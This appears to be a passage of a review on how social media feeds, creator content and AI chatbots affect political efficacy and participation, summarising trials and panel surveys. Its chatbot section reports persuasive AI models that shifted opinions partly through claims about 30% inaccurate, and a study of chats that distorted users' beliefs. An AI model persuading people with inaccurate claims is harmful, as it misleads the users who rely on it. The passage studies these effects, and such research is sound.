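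The trial did not measure political outcomes, and most of the help people need has nothing to do with politics. But Ana, the invented bus driver, misses out on this kind of conversation when a chatbot drafts her letter to the council.

Two weeks after the break, the two-week group also felt more competent and more autonomous than the one-day group, each by 0.18 SD. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. The questions were about competence in life generally, not in politics, but the delay suggests that a survey on the last day of a trial could miss some effects. However, 76% of the two-week group answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If the people who dropped out of the two groups differed, that could have produced some of the difference in competence and autonomy.

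### Where the time goes

Among participants in the 2020 trial who let the researchers track their app use, those who left Facebook or Instagram spent part of that time on other apps. People who left Facebook spent about two more minutes a day on Instagram, eight more on other social apps and one more on news apps. Together, these increases equaled about 26% of the 43 minutes a day that the comparison group spent on Facebook's app. People who left Instagram spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps, and their added time on all replacement apps equaled about 57% of the time the comparison group spent on Instagram.

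These trials therefore measure the effect of one platform compared with whatever people do instead. If a minute on YouTube or Snapchat discouraged people as much as a minute on Instagram, the trial would detect only about half of Instagram's harm. A null result could mean that Instagram is harmless or that its competitors are just as harmful.

The Bosnian team reduced this problem by excluding regular users of Twitter and Reddit. Blocking many services at once, as Zhao and colleagues did with AI assistants, is more thorough, but fewer people may agree to it.

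Quitting doesn't seem to send people to better sources of news, either. People in the 2020 trial got political information slightly less often overall. In France, Arceneaux and colleagues sent half of the paid group four messages with advice such as checking information against other sources. The people who got the messages knew more about political news midway through the trial, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

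Leaving social media removes friends' posts, news, ads and the recommender system all at once, so the trials also cannot show which of these removals caused an effect. Experiments that change only how a feed ranks posts can isolate the effect of the recommender system.

### Whether stopping exposure reverses its effects

Like six weeks without political ads, even a perfect break from every feed might not undo years of exposure. Suppose that scrolling has lowered people's external efficacy by an amount *L*, and that those who stop recover a share *r* of the remaining loss each month. If people who carry on stay where they are, the gap between the two groups after *t* months is:

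gap = *L* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>]

A loss of 0.3 SD would be a serious decline. If people who leave social media recover half of the remaining loss each month, the gap between them and people who stay would be about 0.16 SD after five weeks, and a trial as large as the one in 2020 would easily detect it. If they recover 5% a month, the gap would be less than 0.02 SD, which the researchers would probably miss.

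A null result from a deactivation experiment is therefore good evidence against damage that fades within weeks, but poor evidence against lasting damage. This limitation matters for concerns about civic agency because lasting damage is more serious.

Some effects may not fade at all when exposure stops. If years of clips have convinced Ana that the council ignores residents, leaving the app will not change her mind. She would need a new experience, such as seeing the council adopt a residents' proposal, and she may have to wait a long time for that. Benefits can also last. If she joined a tenants' group through Facebook, she can remain a member after closing her account.

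One result hints that effects build up with use. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while the amount of time they normally spent on it each day made no difference. We would expect this if the effects accumulated over months or years and partly reversed within two weeks. However, people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may respond differently to a break for other reasons.

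The timing of the 2020 trial also makes its turnout result less informative about slow effects. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, people hear about the election from many sources besides social media. Five weeks without Facebook might affect turnout more before a local election that gets little coverage elsewhere.

### The people who volunteer and the society they stay in

Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, and 19,857 ended up in the main sample, or about one in 530. The participants were more liberal and more engaged with civic content than Facebook users in general. Allcott and colleagues weighted the sample to correct for this, but the payment also affected who took part. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 stayed out of the trial, and Facebook may play the largest part in their lives.

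A more basic limitation is that the rest of society stays online. Felton (2026) argues that trials usually test what happens when one person quits while their peers continue, whereas critics of social media worry about mass adoption. If Ana leaves Facebook, her colleagues still discuss what they saw there, and councilors still pay attention to angry posts. A local newspaper that closed because its advertisers moved online does not reopen. These changes affect both groups in a trial, so comparing the groups cannot reveal them.

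Society-wide effects arise only when many people are exposed at once, and they need not be harmful. If everyone left Facebook, people might organize elsewhere, and participation might fall by less than it did among the few who left in 2020. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying groups of friends to leave together. That could show how much of the effect depends on friends, but it would not reverse society-wide changes such as the loss of a newspaper.

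### Habits after the payments end

In the weeks after the 2020 trial's payments ended, the people who had been away for longer spent 23% less time on Facebook, or 15% less on Instagram, than the comparison group. These figures come from Meta's own records, so they don't depend on people's memories. The 2018 trial also found a large and lasting drop in Facebook use. The evidence that chatbot use stays lower after a break is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found lower self-reported use two weeks after the break, but no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that some participants shared.

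One explanation is that people had been using the platforms partly out of habit, and a few weeks away weakened that habit. They may also have discovered that they preferred life with less Facebook. People who left it in 2020 came to trust political information from Facebook slightly less, and participants in the 2018 trial valued Facebook less afterward. Either way, a change in someone's routine can outlast its cause. Civic routines might work the same way. If a feed crowded out local news for a few months, some people might not go back to the news even after they stopped using the feed, though none of these trials tested that.

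Because the drop lasted, people's exposure also continued to differ after the trial because of random assignment rather than their own preferences. Researchers could therefore look for slow effects by surveying the same people again much later. Allcott and colleagues surveyed them in December 2020 and found no significant effect on perceived legitimacy, but the payments had ended only about a month earlier. Even with a longer follow-up, a slow effect would be hard to detect. If normal Facebook use lowered external efficacy by 0.02 SD a month, using it 23% less would prevent a loss of about 0.005 SD a month, or 0.055 SD in a year. A trial with 20,000 people could just about detect that, provided most of them answered the later survey and the drop in use lasted all year.

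## Experiments that change what people see in their feeds

Instead of paying people to leave a platform, researchers can keep them on it and change their feeds.

### How software ranks a feed

When someone opens an app, the platform gathers posts it could show, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. It then estimates how likely the person is to like each post, comment on it or keep watching. In a simplified version, the software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

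score = *w*<sub>like</sub> × P(like) + *w*<sub>comment</sub> × P(comment) + …

Suppose a like counts 1 point and a comment counts 5. Ana, the invented bus driver, has a 4% chance of liking a notice about a council meeting and a 0.4% chance of commenting on it, so the notice scores 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.06. She has a 3% chance of liking an angry clip about the council and a 3% chance of commenting on it, so the clip scores 0.03 + 0.15, or 0.18. The clip ranks first, although Ana is more likely to like the notice. If comments counted 0, the notice would rank first.

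Experimenters can change the order of posts, the mix of posts, or the accounts a person follows, sometimes without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension that collected the top 30 to 50 items whenever a participant opened Facebook, Reddit or X. The researchers' server then reordered the items, and in some versions deleted or added some, before the participant saw them.

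### Newest posts first

The simplest alternative to prediction is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Twitter, now X, started with this kind of feed, and when it introduced a personalized one, it kept a random group of nearly two million daily active accounts on the chronological version. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to show that personalization amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. A control group that large, kept for long enough, would be close to ideal for detecting a slow effect. But the study measured how far political content spread and did not measure whether its readers became more or less active as citizens.

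*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. The trial was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the ad and deactivation trials. Participants spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in survey measures of polarization, political knowledge or offline political participation. Stray and colleagues describe this trial and three others from the collaboration as finding "robust null effects" on political attitudes.

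Switching people to a chronological feed both changes how posts are ranked and shortens people's visits, so any effect of seeing different posts is mixed with the effect of seeing fewer. The trial also took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, and a later experiment on X suggests that this prior use matters a great deal.

### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Effects of X's Recommender Algorithm*, randomly assigned active X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants therefore switched feeds, which let the researchers compare the effects of turning the algorithm on and off.

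According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which summarizes the trial, people who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X, and their political opinions became more conservative. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change in the other direction. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

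The accounts people followed help explain the difference. The algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after switching to the chronological feed, so the activists' posts still appeared there.

This makes many null results weaker evidence that algorithms have no effect. If an algorithm has already shaped whom people follow, turning it off for a few weeks removes only part of its influence. The 2020 trial by Guess and colleagues is therefore better evidence that switching to a chronological feed does not quickly change people than that the algorithm never changed them.

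Effects could also build up through the accounts people follow. Suppose an algorithm leads someone to follow two new accounts a month, and each month the person unfollows 5% of those already added. After two months, the feed includes about four such accounts. After two years, it includes about 28, and the number is still rising toward 40. A seven-week trial would capture only the start of this process.

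The process is not inherently harmful to civic agency. A feed that leads Ana to accounts mocking the council could also lead her to a tenants' group that tells her when to turn up. The main findings of Gauthier and colleagues concern engagement and opinions, so they show how a feed could have lasting effects on agency, but not that it does.

The results of a short trial can also depend on when it runs. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* estimates that a chronological feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months. A seven-week trial could easily fall in a period that doesn't reflect the average.

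### Six months of alternative rankings

Stray and colleagues ran a much longer trial, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these only reordered posts. Both moved up posts that a classifier rated as showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also moved down insults and moral outrage.

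The other three changed the mix of content in the feed. One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and another replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both parties. The third added news from 95 credible outlets, matched to each user's interests.

The five alternatives reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.027 SD, which narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. For comparison, the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

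The article does not name efficacy or turnout among its outcomes. News knowledge is the named outcome closest to civic agency, and the null result is mildly discouraging because one of the alternatives was meant to increase it. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their ordinary feeds on their phones. Dropout was also heavy, with 16,823 responses to the first survey and 3,739 to the last, although the researchers found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed.

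A comparison with a shorter trial gives little evidence that these effects grew over time. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) changed how many hostile partisan posts X users saw. After about a week, their feelings toward the other party had shifted by about two points, slightly more than in the six-month trial. The treatments differed, so this doesn't prove that effects level off. But if a feed's effect on polarization doubled every month, six months should have produced a much larger shift.

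Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects they measured had leveled off, because earlier research found that users adjust to platform changes over about three months. That guess is reasonable for habits of use but weaker for civic agency, which may depend on events that happen only once a year, such as a local election that someone does or doesn't hear about.

### Following new creators for five months

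The trial most relevant to civic agency changed whom people followed, not how their feeds were ranked. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged most of them to follow five creators they did not already follow. Like the switch to an algorithmic feed on X, this tests the effect of starting exposure rather than stopping it.

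The creators came from three pools of 20, and an algorithm matched them to each participant's interests:

- Political creators commented on the news from a progressive standpoint, and 77% of their videos were political.
- Mostly apolitical creators covered subjects such as food, fashion or art, but occasionally made fact-checked videos about policy for the Better Internet Initiative, a program that supports such work. About 20% of their videos were political.
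- Nonpolitical creators made comedy, travel and music videos, among others, and about 10% of their videos touched on politics.

Managers of the Better Internet Initiative helped design the trial but had no access to the data.

Recommending creators had only a modest effect on what people watched, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes about their creators' latest videos. They asked only about nonpolitical details to avoid teaching politics through the quizzes. People in the quiz groups reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator, and the YouTube histories some of them shared confirmed they had watched far more than the control group. The main results compare these quiz groups with people who received no encouragement.

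Political knowledge rose most clearly. Just before the election, the control group averaged 43% correct on three questions about political news. People following political creators scored 19 percentage points higher, and those following mostly apolitical creators scored about 10 points higher. Even followers of nonpolitical creators scored about five points higher, possibly because the quizzes led them to spend more time on social media.

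Participants' policy views also changed. Just before the election, followers of both kinds of progressive creator were about 0.1 SD more liberal than followers of nonpolitical creators, partly because the nonpolitical group had moved to the right. In January, participants divided $100 among charities and campaigning groups, and the researchers paid out a random selection of these choices. In the control group, 61% gave something to a liberal cause. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical progressive creators and nine points higher among followers of political ones.

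Chmel and colleagues found no significant effect on offline participation, including registration, voting, protest and other political activities, even though some of the videos urged viewers to register or vote. This may be because turnout was unusually high that year, leaving few people to mobilize, or because learning about politics and agreeing with a creator do little to make a person act. The study cannot separate these explanations, but its results fit the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that the chatbots that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures.

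The turnout evidence is also weak, because only 1,771 participants allowed the researchers to look for them in voter records. If they were spread evenly across the trial, each quiz group had about 136 of them and the control group about 272. A simple comparison of turnout would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, though adjusting for past behavior would narrow it. Self-reports are a poor substitute, because records indicated that 28% of participants had claimed to vote when they hadn't.

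Chmel and colleagues cite another Instagram trial, *Effects of Political Recommendations on Instagram* (Derksen and Guess, 2025), in which restoring the platform's algorithmic recommendations modestly increased verified turnout, especially among younger users who leaned toward Trump. This suggests that changing a feed can lead some people to vote, even if adding five new creators does not.

### More knowledge without more efficacy

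Chmel and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they believed that individuals, groups and young people could bring about political change. They combined the answers into one efficacy score from 1 to 5. The control group averaged about 3.7, and none of the quiz groups differed significantly from it.

The table compares each quiz group with the control group. The efficacy figures are in standard deviations, converted from points on the five-point scale. All the intervals are approximate because they come from rounded standard errors.

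| Outcome (95% interval) | Political creators | Mostly apolitical creators | Nonpolitical creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about political news, January (percentage points) | +14 (+10 to +19) | +8 (+4 to +13) | +6 (+1 to +11) |
| Participation, January (SD) | 0.00 (−0.10 to +0.10) | −0.02 (−0.13 to +0.09) | +0.07 (−0.04 to +0.19) |
| Efficacy, late October (SD) | 0.00 (−0.13 to +0.12) | −0.03 (−0.16 to +0.09) | 0.00 (−0.12 to +0.13) |
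| Efficacy, January (SD) | −0.06 (−0.19 to +0.08) | +0.03 (−0.10 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.14 to +0.13) |

Knowledge is evidently a poor proxy for efficacy. People who followed political creators learned a good deal and said they followed politics more closely, but they did not come to feel that people like them could change more. Chmel and colleagues point to the mood at the time. Progressive creators were unhappy with their own party after Joe Biden's late withdrawal from the race, and then their side lost the election. Followers of conservative creators might have felt more powerful that January, regardless of their actual influence.

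Each quiz group began with only about 360 people, and the intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. Among followers of political creators, the January result is consistent with anything from a 0.19 SD fall in efficacy to a small rise. A fall that large would be nearly five times the average that Lau and colleagues found for negative campaigning. The participation results rule out a large increase, but not a decline as big as the 0.09 SD that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Instagram.

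The trial could easily have missed a slow decline. If the new creators lowered efficacy by 0.02 SD a month, the loss after four and a half months would be 0.09 SD, well inside the interval. The trial would have needed roughly four or five times as many people to have a good chance of detecting a loss that small.

Another weakness is that the score mixes beliefs about oneself with beliefs about groups and does not separate internal from external efficacy. Someone who felt better informed but more convinced that politicians ignore young people might end up with the same score as before.

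The article's table shows that trust in elections, scientists, doctors and journalists was 0.09 SD higher in January among followers of political creators and 0.13 SD higher among followers of nonpolitical ones, although the article describes the effects on trust as not significant. With so many outcomes, these could be chance findings, but they make it less likely that a few more hours of social media was making people broadly cynical.

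### What the extra months added

Several effects in the creator trial shrank between the two surveys. Followers of political creators scored 0.36 SD above the control group on a combined measure of political knowledge and attention in October, and 0.28 SD above it in January. The gap in policy views between followers of progressive and nonpolitical creators had disappeared by January, although the difference in donations suggests that some change in political preferences remained. The election had passed by then and the knowledge questions were different, so fading may not be the only reason for the decline. Still, the results don't support the idea that effects on knowledge or opinion keep growing with each month of exposure.

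Chmel and colleagues conclude that researchers could run shorter trials without losing much. That is probably right for opinions in an election season, but it does not carry over to efficacy. The same trial found no clear effect on efficacy at either date and could not have detected a small monthly loss. None of the other feed trials described here has efficacy among its main results, so there is no second long trial to combine with this one.

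After the last quiz, people in the quiz groups kept watching several videos a week from their assigned creators, according to their YouTube histories. They were also about 40 points more likely than the control group to answer questions about videos posted after the payments ended. As on X, a temporary push changed whom people followed, and the new exposure continued after the push ended. The follow-up covered only about a month, and people had watched far more in weeks when a quiz was open, so some of these new habits may not have lasted.

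Apart from the assigned creators' videos, what people watched on YouTube did not become significantly more or less political or liberal. There was little sign over the five months that the algorithm responded to the new accounts by recommending many more like them, which could have compounded the exposure. The assigned creators made up only about 6% of the YouTube videos that followers of the two progressive groups watched. The trial was long, but it changed only a small part of what people saw.

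## Persuasive chatbots and everyday AI assistants

A chatbot can answer each user's particular doubts, whereas a post in a feed is the same for everyone who sees it. Few experiments on political chatbots test whether such answers change people's willingness to take part in politics, and even the longer ones described here follow people for little more than a month.

### Nine minutes of argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied political persuasion by AI among nearly 77,000 UK adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

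Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average version of the chatbot shifted agreement by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from factual claims. Chatbots told to offer facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But the versions that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. People could leave such a conversation feeling better informed than they are.

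The experiments measured agreement with policy statements, not efficacy or turnout. Newer work has mostly compared AI with stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, but it also measured attitudes.

### Intentions to vote in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked about voting in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American sample had 2,306 people (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

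In the US, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

Participants also rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher these ratings were after talking with a chatbot supporting the participant's own candidate than after talking with one supporting the opponent. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the chatbot.

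| Election | Supporters of | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| US | Donald Trump | +2.2 (+0.9 to +3.5) |
| US | Kamala Harris | +2.1 (+1.1 to +3.2) |
| Canada | Mark Carney | +0.5 (−1.8 to +2.7) |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | +1.6 (−0.9 to +4.0) |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | +4.4 (+1.0 to +7.8) |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | −2.0 (−6.1 to +2.0) |

A positive difference could mean that the friendly chatbot encouraged people or that the opposing one discouraged them, as attack ads might. Lin and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the conversation and concluded that the American effect was encouragement, since ratings rose by about 2.5 points after a friendly conversation and hardly changed after an opposing one.

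Changes like these are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people may answer differently the second time whatever happens in between. At least half of the American participants had also started at 100, so their ratings could only stay the same or fall. Among them, Trump supporters rated themselves 0.8 points more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot that favored their candidate than after talking to an opposing one, and the difference for Harris supporters was 0.5 points. Since nobody could rise above 100, ratings must have fallen slightly more among those who talked to the opposing chatbot. This is a faint sign that the opposing chatbot discouraged committed voters, but the effect is tiny and the researchers had not planned to divide people this way.

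### How much lasts

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. In the main analysis, they measured how much of each person's immediate change remained. For likelihood of voting, 39% remained among Harris supporters and 44% among Trump supporters.

These figures could be an artifact of random error in people's answers. Suppose the conversation did nothing and any two of a person's answers correlate at 0.8. Someone whose first answer happened to be unusually low would tend to score higher both right after the conversation and a month later, which would look like a lasting change. Even after controlling for the first answer, as the researchers did, the calculation would give 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. Their simulations supported the method but included no such error in the first answer.

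Comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up avoids this problem. The differences in voting likelihood were then 42% and 36% of their original size, but neither was clearly different from zero. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but the data are also consistent with no lasting effect. In 2025 experiments on opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

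An effect that fades at this rate could still build up in someone who uses a chatbot every day. If 40% of an effect remains after 30 days, and it fades at a steady rate, about 97% remains from one day to the next. With one conversation a day, the total would level off at about 33 times the effect of a single conversation, with most of the rise in the first three months. A chatbot that lowered internal efficacy by 0.005 SD each time would eventually lower it by about 0.17 SD. No experiment with a single conversation could realistically detect a change as small as 0.005 SD. The calculation assumes that later conversations have as much effect as the first, which is doubtful because people may tire of the chatbot or learn to discount it.

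### Confidence and willingness to act

Few of these experiments come close to measuring efficacy. In *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), people in the US and India discussed issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot. Before and after, they answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence that they understood it, which is a narrow form of internal efficacy. The study's main conclusion is that engagement and efficacy matter more than explanations. If so, even a perfect explanation of a ballot measure may do little for a user who reads it passively. But people largely determine how engaged they are, so a link between engagement and learning doesn't show that making a chatbot more engaging would help.

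The petition experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 give the best evidence on whether chatbots change what people do. In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Among the 15 versions of the chatbot, the ones that people reported learning more from also changed their opinions more (the correlation between average learning and the effect on opinions was 0.87). The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

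The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to act. One, called "impact efficacy", gave people information about the difference acting could make. Others helped people plan when and how they would act, or asked for small commitments before larger ones. All eight raised signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. Supplying facts about the issue raised it the least, although this strategy was the most effective at changing opinions. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most.

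These are large effects on an easy action, but the evidence for harder actions is weaker. The first experiment also let participants raise money for the organization behind the petition by clicking the screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, and this increase was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and the researchers doubt that campaigns could easily get people to do so outside a paid survey.

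Political participation also involves being willing to deal with opponents. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested rewordings to one of two people arguing online. Both people became more willing to give political opponents space to express their views, while their own policy positions stayed the same. In a related experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had a chatbot play a Democrat or Republican and measured anti-democratic attitudes and willingness to talk again with the group the chatbot represented. None of these outcomes is a measure of efficacy, but both studies suggest that AI can be designed to make disagreement easier to bear, which might keep some people in political conversations they would otherwise avoid.

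### What people ask chatbots for

Outside experiments, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, and most of their political requests are the practical ones that Zu described. Political use was more common in countries with more restricted media and internet access, which suggests that some people turn to chatbots because other sources are hard to reach. Even a mediocre assistant could increase their civic agency.

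Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small AI model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a delusion, for example, counted as severe.

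The model also rated warning signs such as dependence on the chatbot and treating it as an authority. Researchers read only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test of agreement. The scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The first screening step also missed about one in ten of the conversations that contained a moderate or severe problem.

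Severe cases were rare. The team found severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture, the category closest to politics, and less than 1% of those on software development, the most common use.

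The team also searched for signs that potential harm had become actual harm. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message the chatbot wrote, in about one in 5,600. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

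Users' ratings depended on whether they noticed the problem. Conversations with signs of actual reality distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of misaligned actions or judgments got far fewer.

### Why transcripts cannot show a lasting effect

Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 rated conversations are harmful and 45 are complaints about simple mistakes. If better models eliminate the mistakes and those ratings disappear, the harmful share rises from 5% to about 9% with no increase in harm. The team considered this explanation, as well as changes in users and in the models, but could not tell which was right.

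Even a clear trend would not show that individual users were changing, because the study did not follow them from one conversation to the next. Suppose Ana, the invented bus driver, has a chatbot write to the council every month and then stops. She may have given up on politics, but she may also have joined a tenants' group or got the evening bus she wanted. The logs would look the same in each case. People who lose interest in politics also drop out of the political conversations that researchers study.

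It is also hard to tell cause from effect. A transcript cannot show whether someone who writes "you know better than me" lost confidence through months of using the chatbot or started using it because they lacked confidence.

### Warnings that might discourage people

Alarm about AI could reduce civic agency even if the AI itself did not. If Ana believes bots have manipulated her neighbors, she may see no point in arguing with those neighbors or accepting a result they voted for.

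*Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested a similar idea in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The study randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about online disinformation, a balanced one that included evidence of disinformation's limited reach, or nothing. Both articles drew on real research.

The alarming article lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (about 0.11 SD, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.37 points). It also raised support for restricting speech online by 0.19 points. It did not detectably change willingness to accept election results or support for democracy as a system. The balanced article affected none of these attitudes.

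Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure efficacy, and people can be dissatisfied with democracy without feeling powerless. Both significant effects were close to the significance threshold, and the researchers called for more tests of the satisfaction result.

The alarming article may have lowered satisfaction through something other than perceived threat, perhaps its general gloom. It raised the perceived threat of disinformation by only 0.17 points, while the balanced article lowered it by 0.81. If perceived threat determined satisfaction, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9 points, but the interval excludes any rise above 0.19.

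Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate as people read one warning after another, which is plausible but untested. Participants who were given nothing to read already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7, so years of news coverage may have caused most of the concern before the experiment began.

The content of a warning probably matters. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke found in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) that people worry more about deceptive uses of AI than about its use to reach voters. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning, shown to people at random before a chatbot tried to change their minds, made them harder to persuade. That warning concerned a conversation they were about to have and could treat with caution. News that disinformation is overwhelming a whole country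 gives readers much less to do about it, so it seems more likely to leave them feeling powerless.

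## Panel surveys that follow the same people

A panel survey questions the same people several times, so researchers can see who changed and whether their media use or their sense of efficacy changed first. If some people lose confidence while as many others gain it, researchers can identify both groups and check what each had been watching. A single survey records only how people feel on one day, and chat logs provide no further data on users who stop writing.

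Because panel surveys do not assign media use at random, researchers rely on the order of events to tell causes from effects, and that order can be misleading.

### Efficacy and participation affect each other

Research on political media mostly assumes that efficacy leads people to take part. But taking part could also change efficacy, for instance if someone speaks at a hearing and gets a useful reply. *Of Attitudes and Engagement* (Gastil and Xenos, 2010) describes a 1985 panel analysis by Steven Finkel that was perhaps the first to test both directions fully. Finkel found that external efficacy and participation each raised the other. Internal efficacy raised participation, but not the reverse.

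The two-way effects were small, with correlations of 0.10 or less. If they were causal, a fall of 1 SD in external efficacy would lower participation by up to 0.1 SD at the next survey, which would then lower efficacy by up to another 0.01 SD. Such a weak downward spiral would add little to the original loss unless each loss lasted a long time.

Later panel studies differ on which kind of efficacy participation changes. In an Australian study, conventional participation raised internal but not external efficacy, the opposite of Finkel's results. Finkel (1987), in *The Effects of Participation on Political Efficacy and Political Support*, found that in West Germany in the mid-1970s, campaigning influenced efficacy, while voting influenced support for the political system and peaceful protest had little effect on either.

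Gastil and Xenos ran a panel survey around the 2004 US elections with 2,872 people who had reported for jury service in King County, Washington. They questioned them again in November and found official voting records for 81% of them. Their first statistical model allowed internal efficacy to affect later news use but not the reverse, and they estimated a positive effect of 0.23. When they allowed effects in both directions, that effect disappeared, and news use appeared to raise internal efficacy, with an effect of 0.24. The two models fitted the data about equally well by the usual measures, although a formal test favored the second. Panel data alone therefore do not establish the direction of an effect, because the result depends on which effects the researchers include in the model.

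In the second model, political activity predicted slightly lower external efficacy (−0.07), contrary to Finkel's result. King County voted heavily for John Kerry, who lost the presidential election, so some activists may have been disappointed. Neither kind of efficacy clearly predicted voting in the official records.

A loss of efficacy may matter most early in life. *Efficacy, emotions and the habit of participation* used the 1990–1992 ANES panel and found that internal efficacy raised participation partly by making people angry about policies that threatened them. This happened mainly among younger citizens, who were still forming the habit of taking part. If a feed lowered young people's efficacy, they might never acquire the habit, and a survey of habitual voters in their fifties would miss the effect.

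### The cross-lagged model

Suppose researchers measure feed use (*x*) and efficacy (*y*) in the same people every six months. The standard tool for analyzing such data is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each answer from both earlier ones:

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *α*<sub>y</sub> + *β*<sub>y</sub>*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*<sub>y</sub>*x*<sub>t−1</sub> + *d*<sub>y,t</sub>

*x*<sub>t</sub> = *α*<sub>x</sub> + *β*<sub>x</sub>*x*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*<sub>x</sub>*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *d*<sub>x,t</sub>

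*t* is the current survey and *t* − 1 is the previous one. Each *α* is a constant, each *β* measures how strongly an earlier answer predicts the same answer later, and each *d* covers everything the model leaves out. The important number, *γ*<sub>y</sub>, is the expected difference in later efficacy between two people who had the same efficacy in the previous survey but differed by one unit of feed use. If *γ*<sub>y</sub> is clearly negative and *γ*<sub>x</sub> is close to zero, researchers usually conclude that feed use lowers efficacy and not the other way round.

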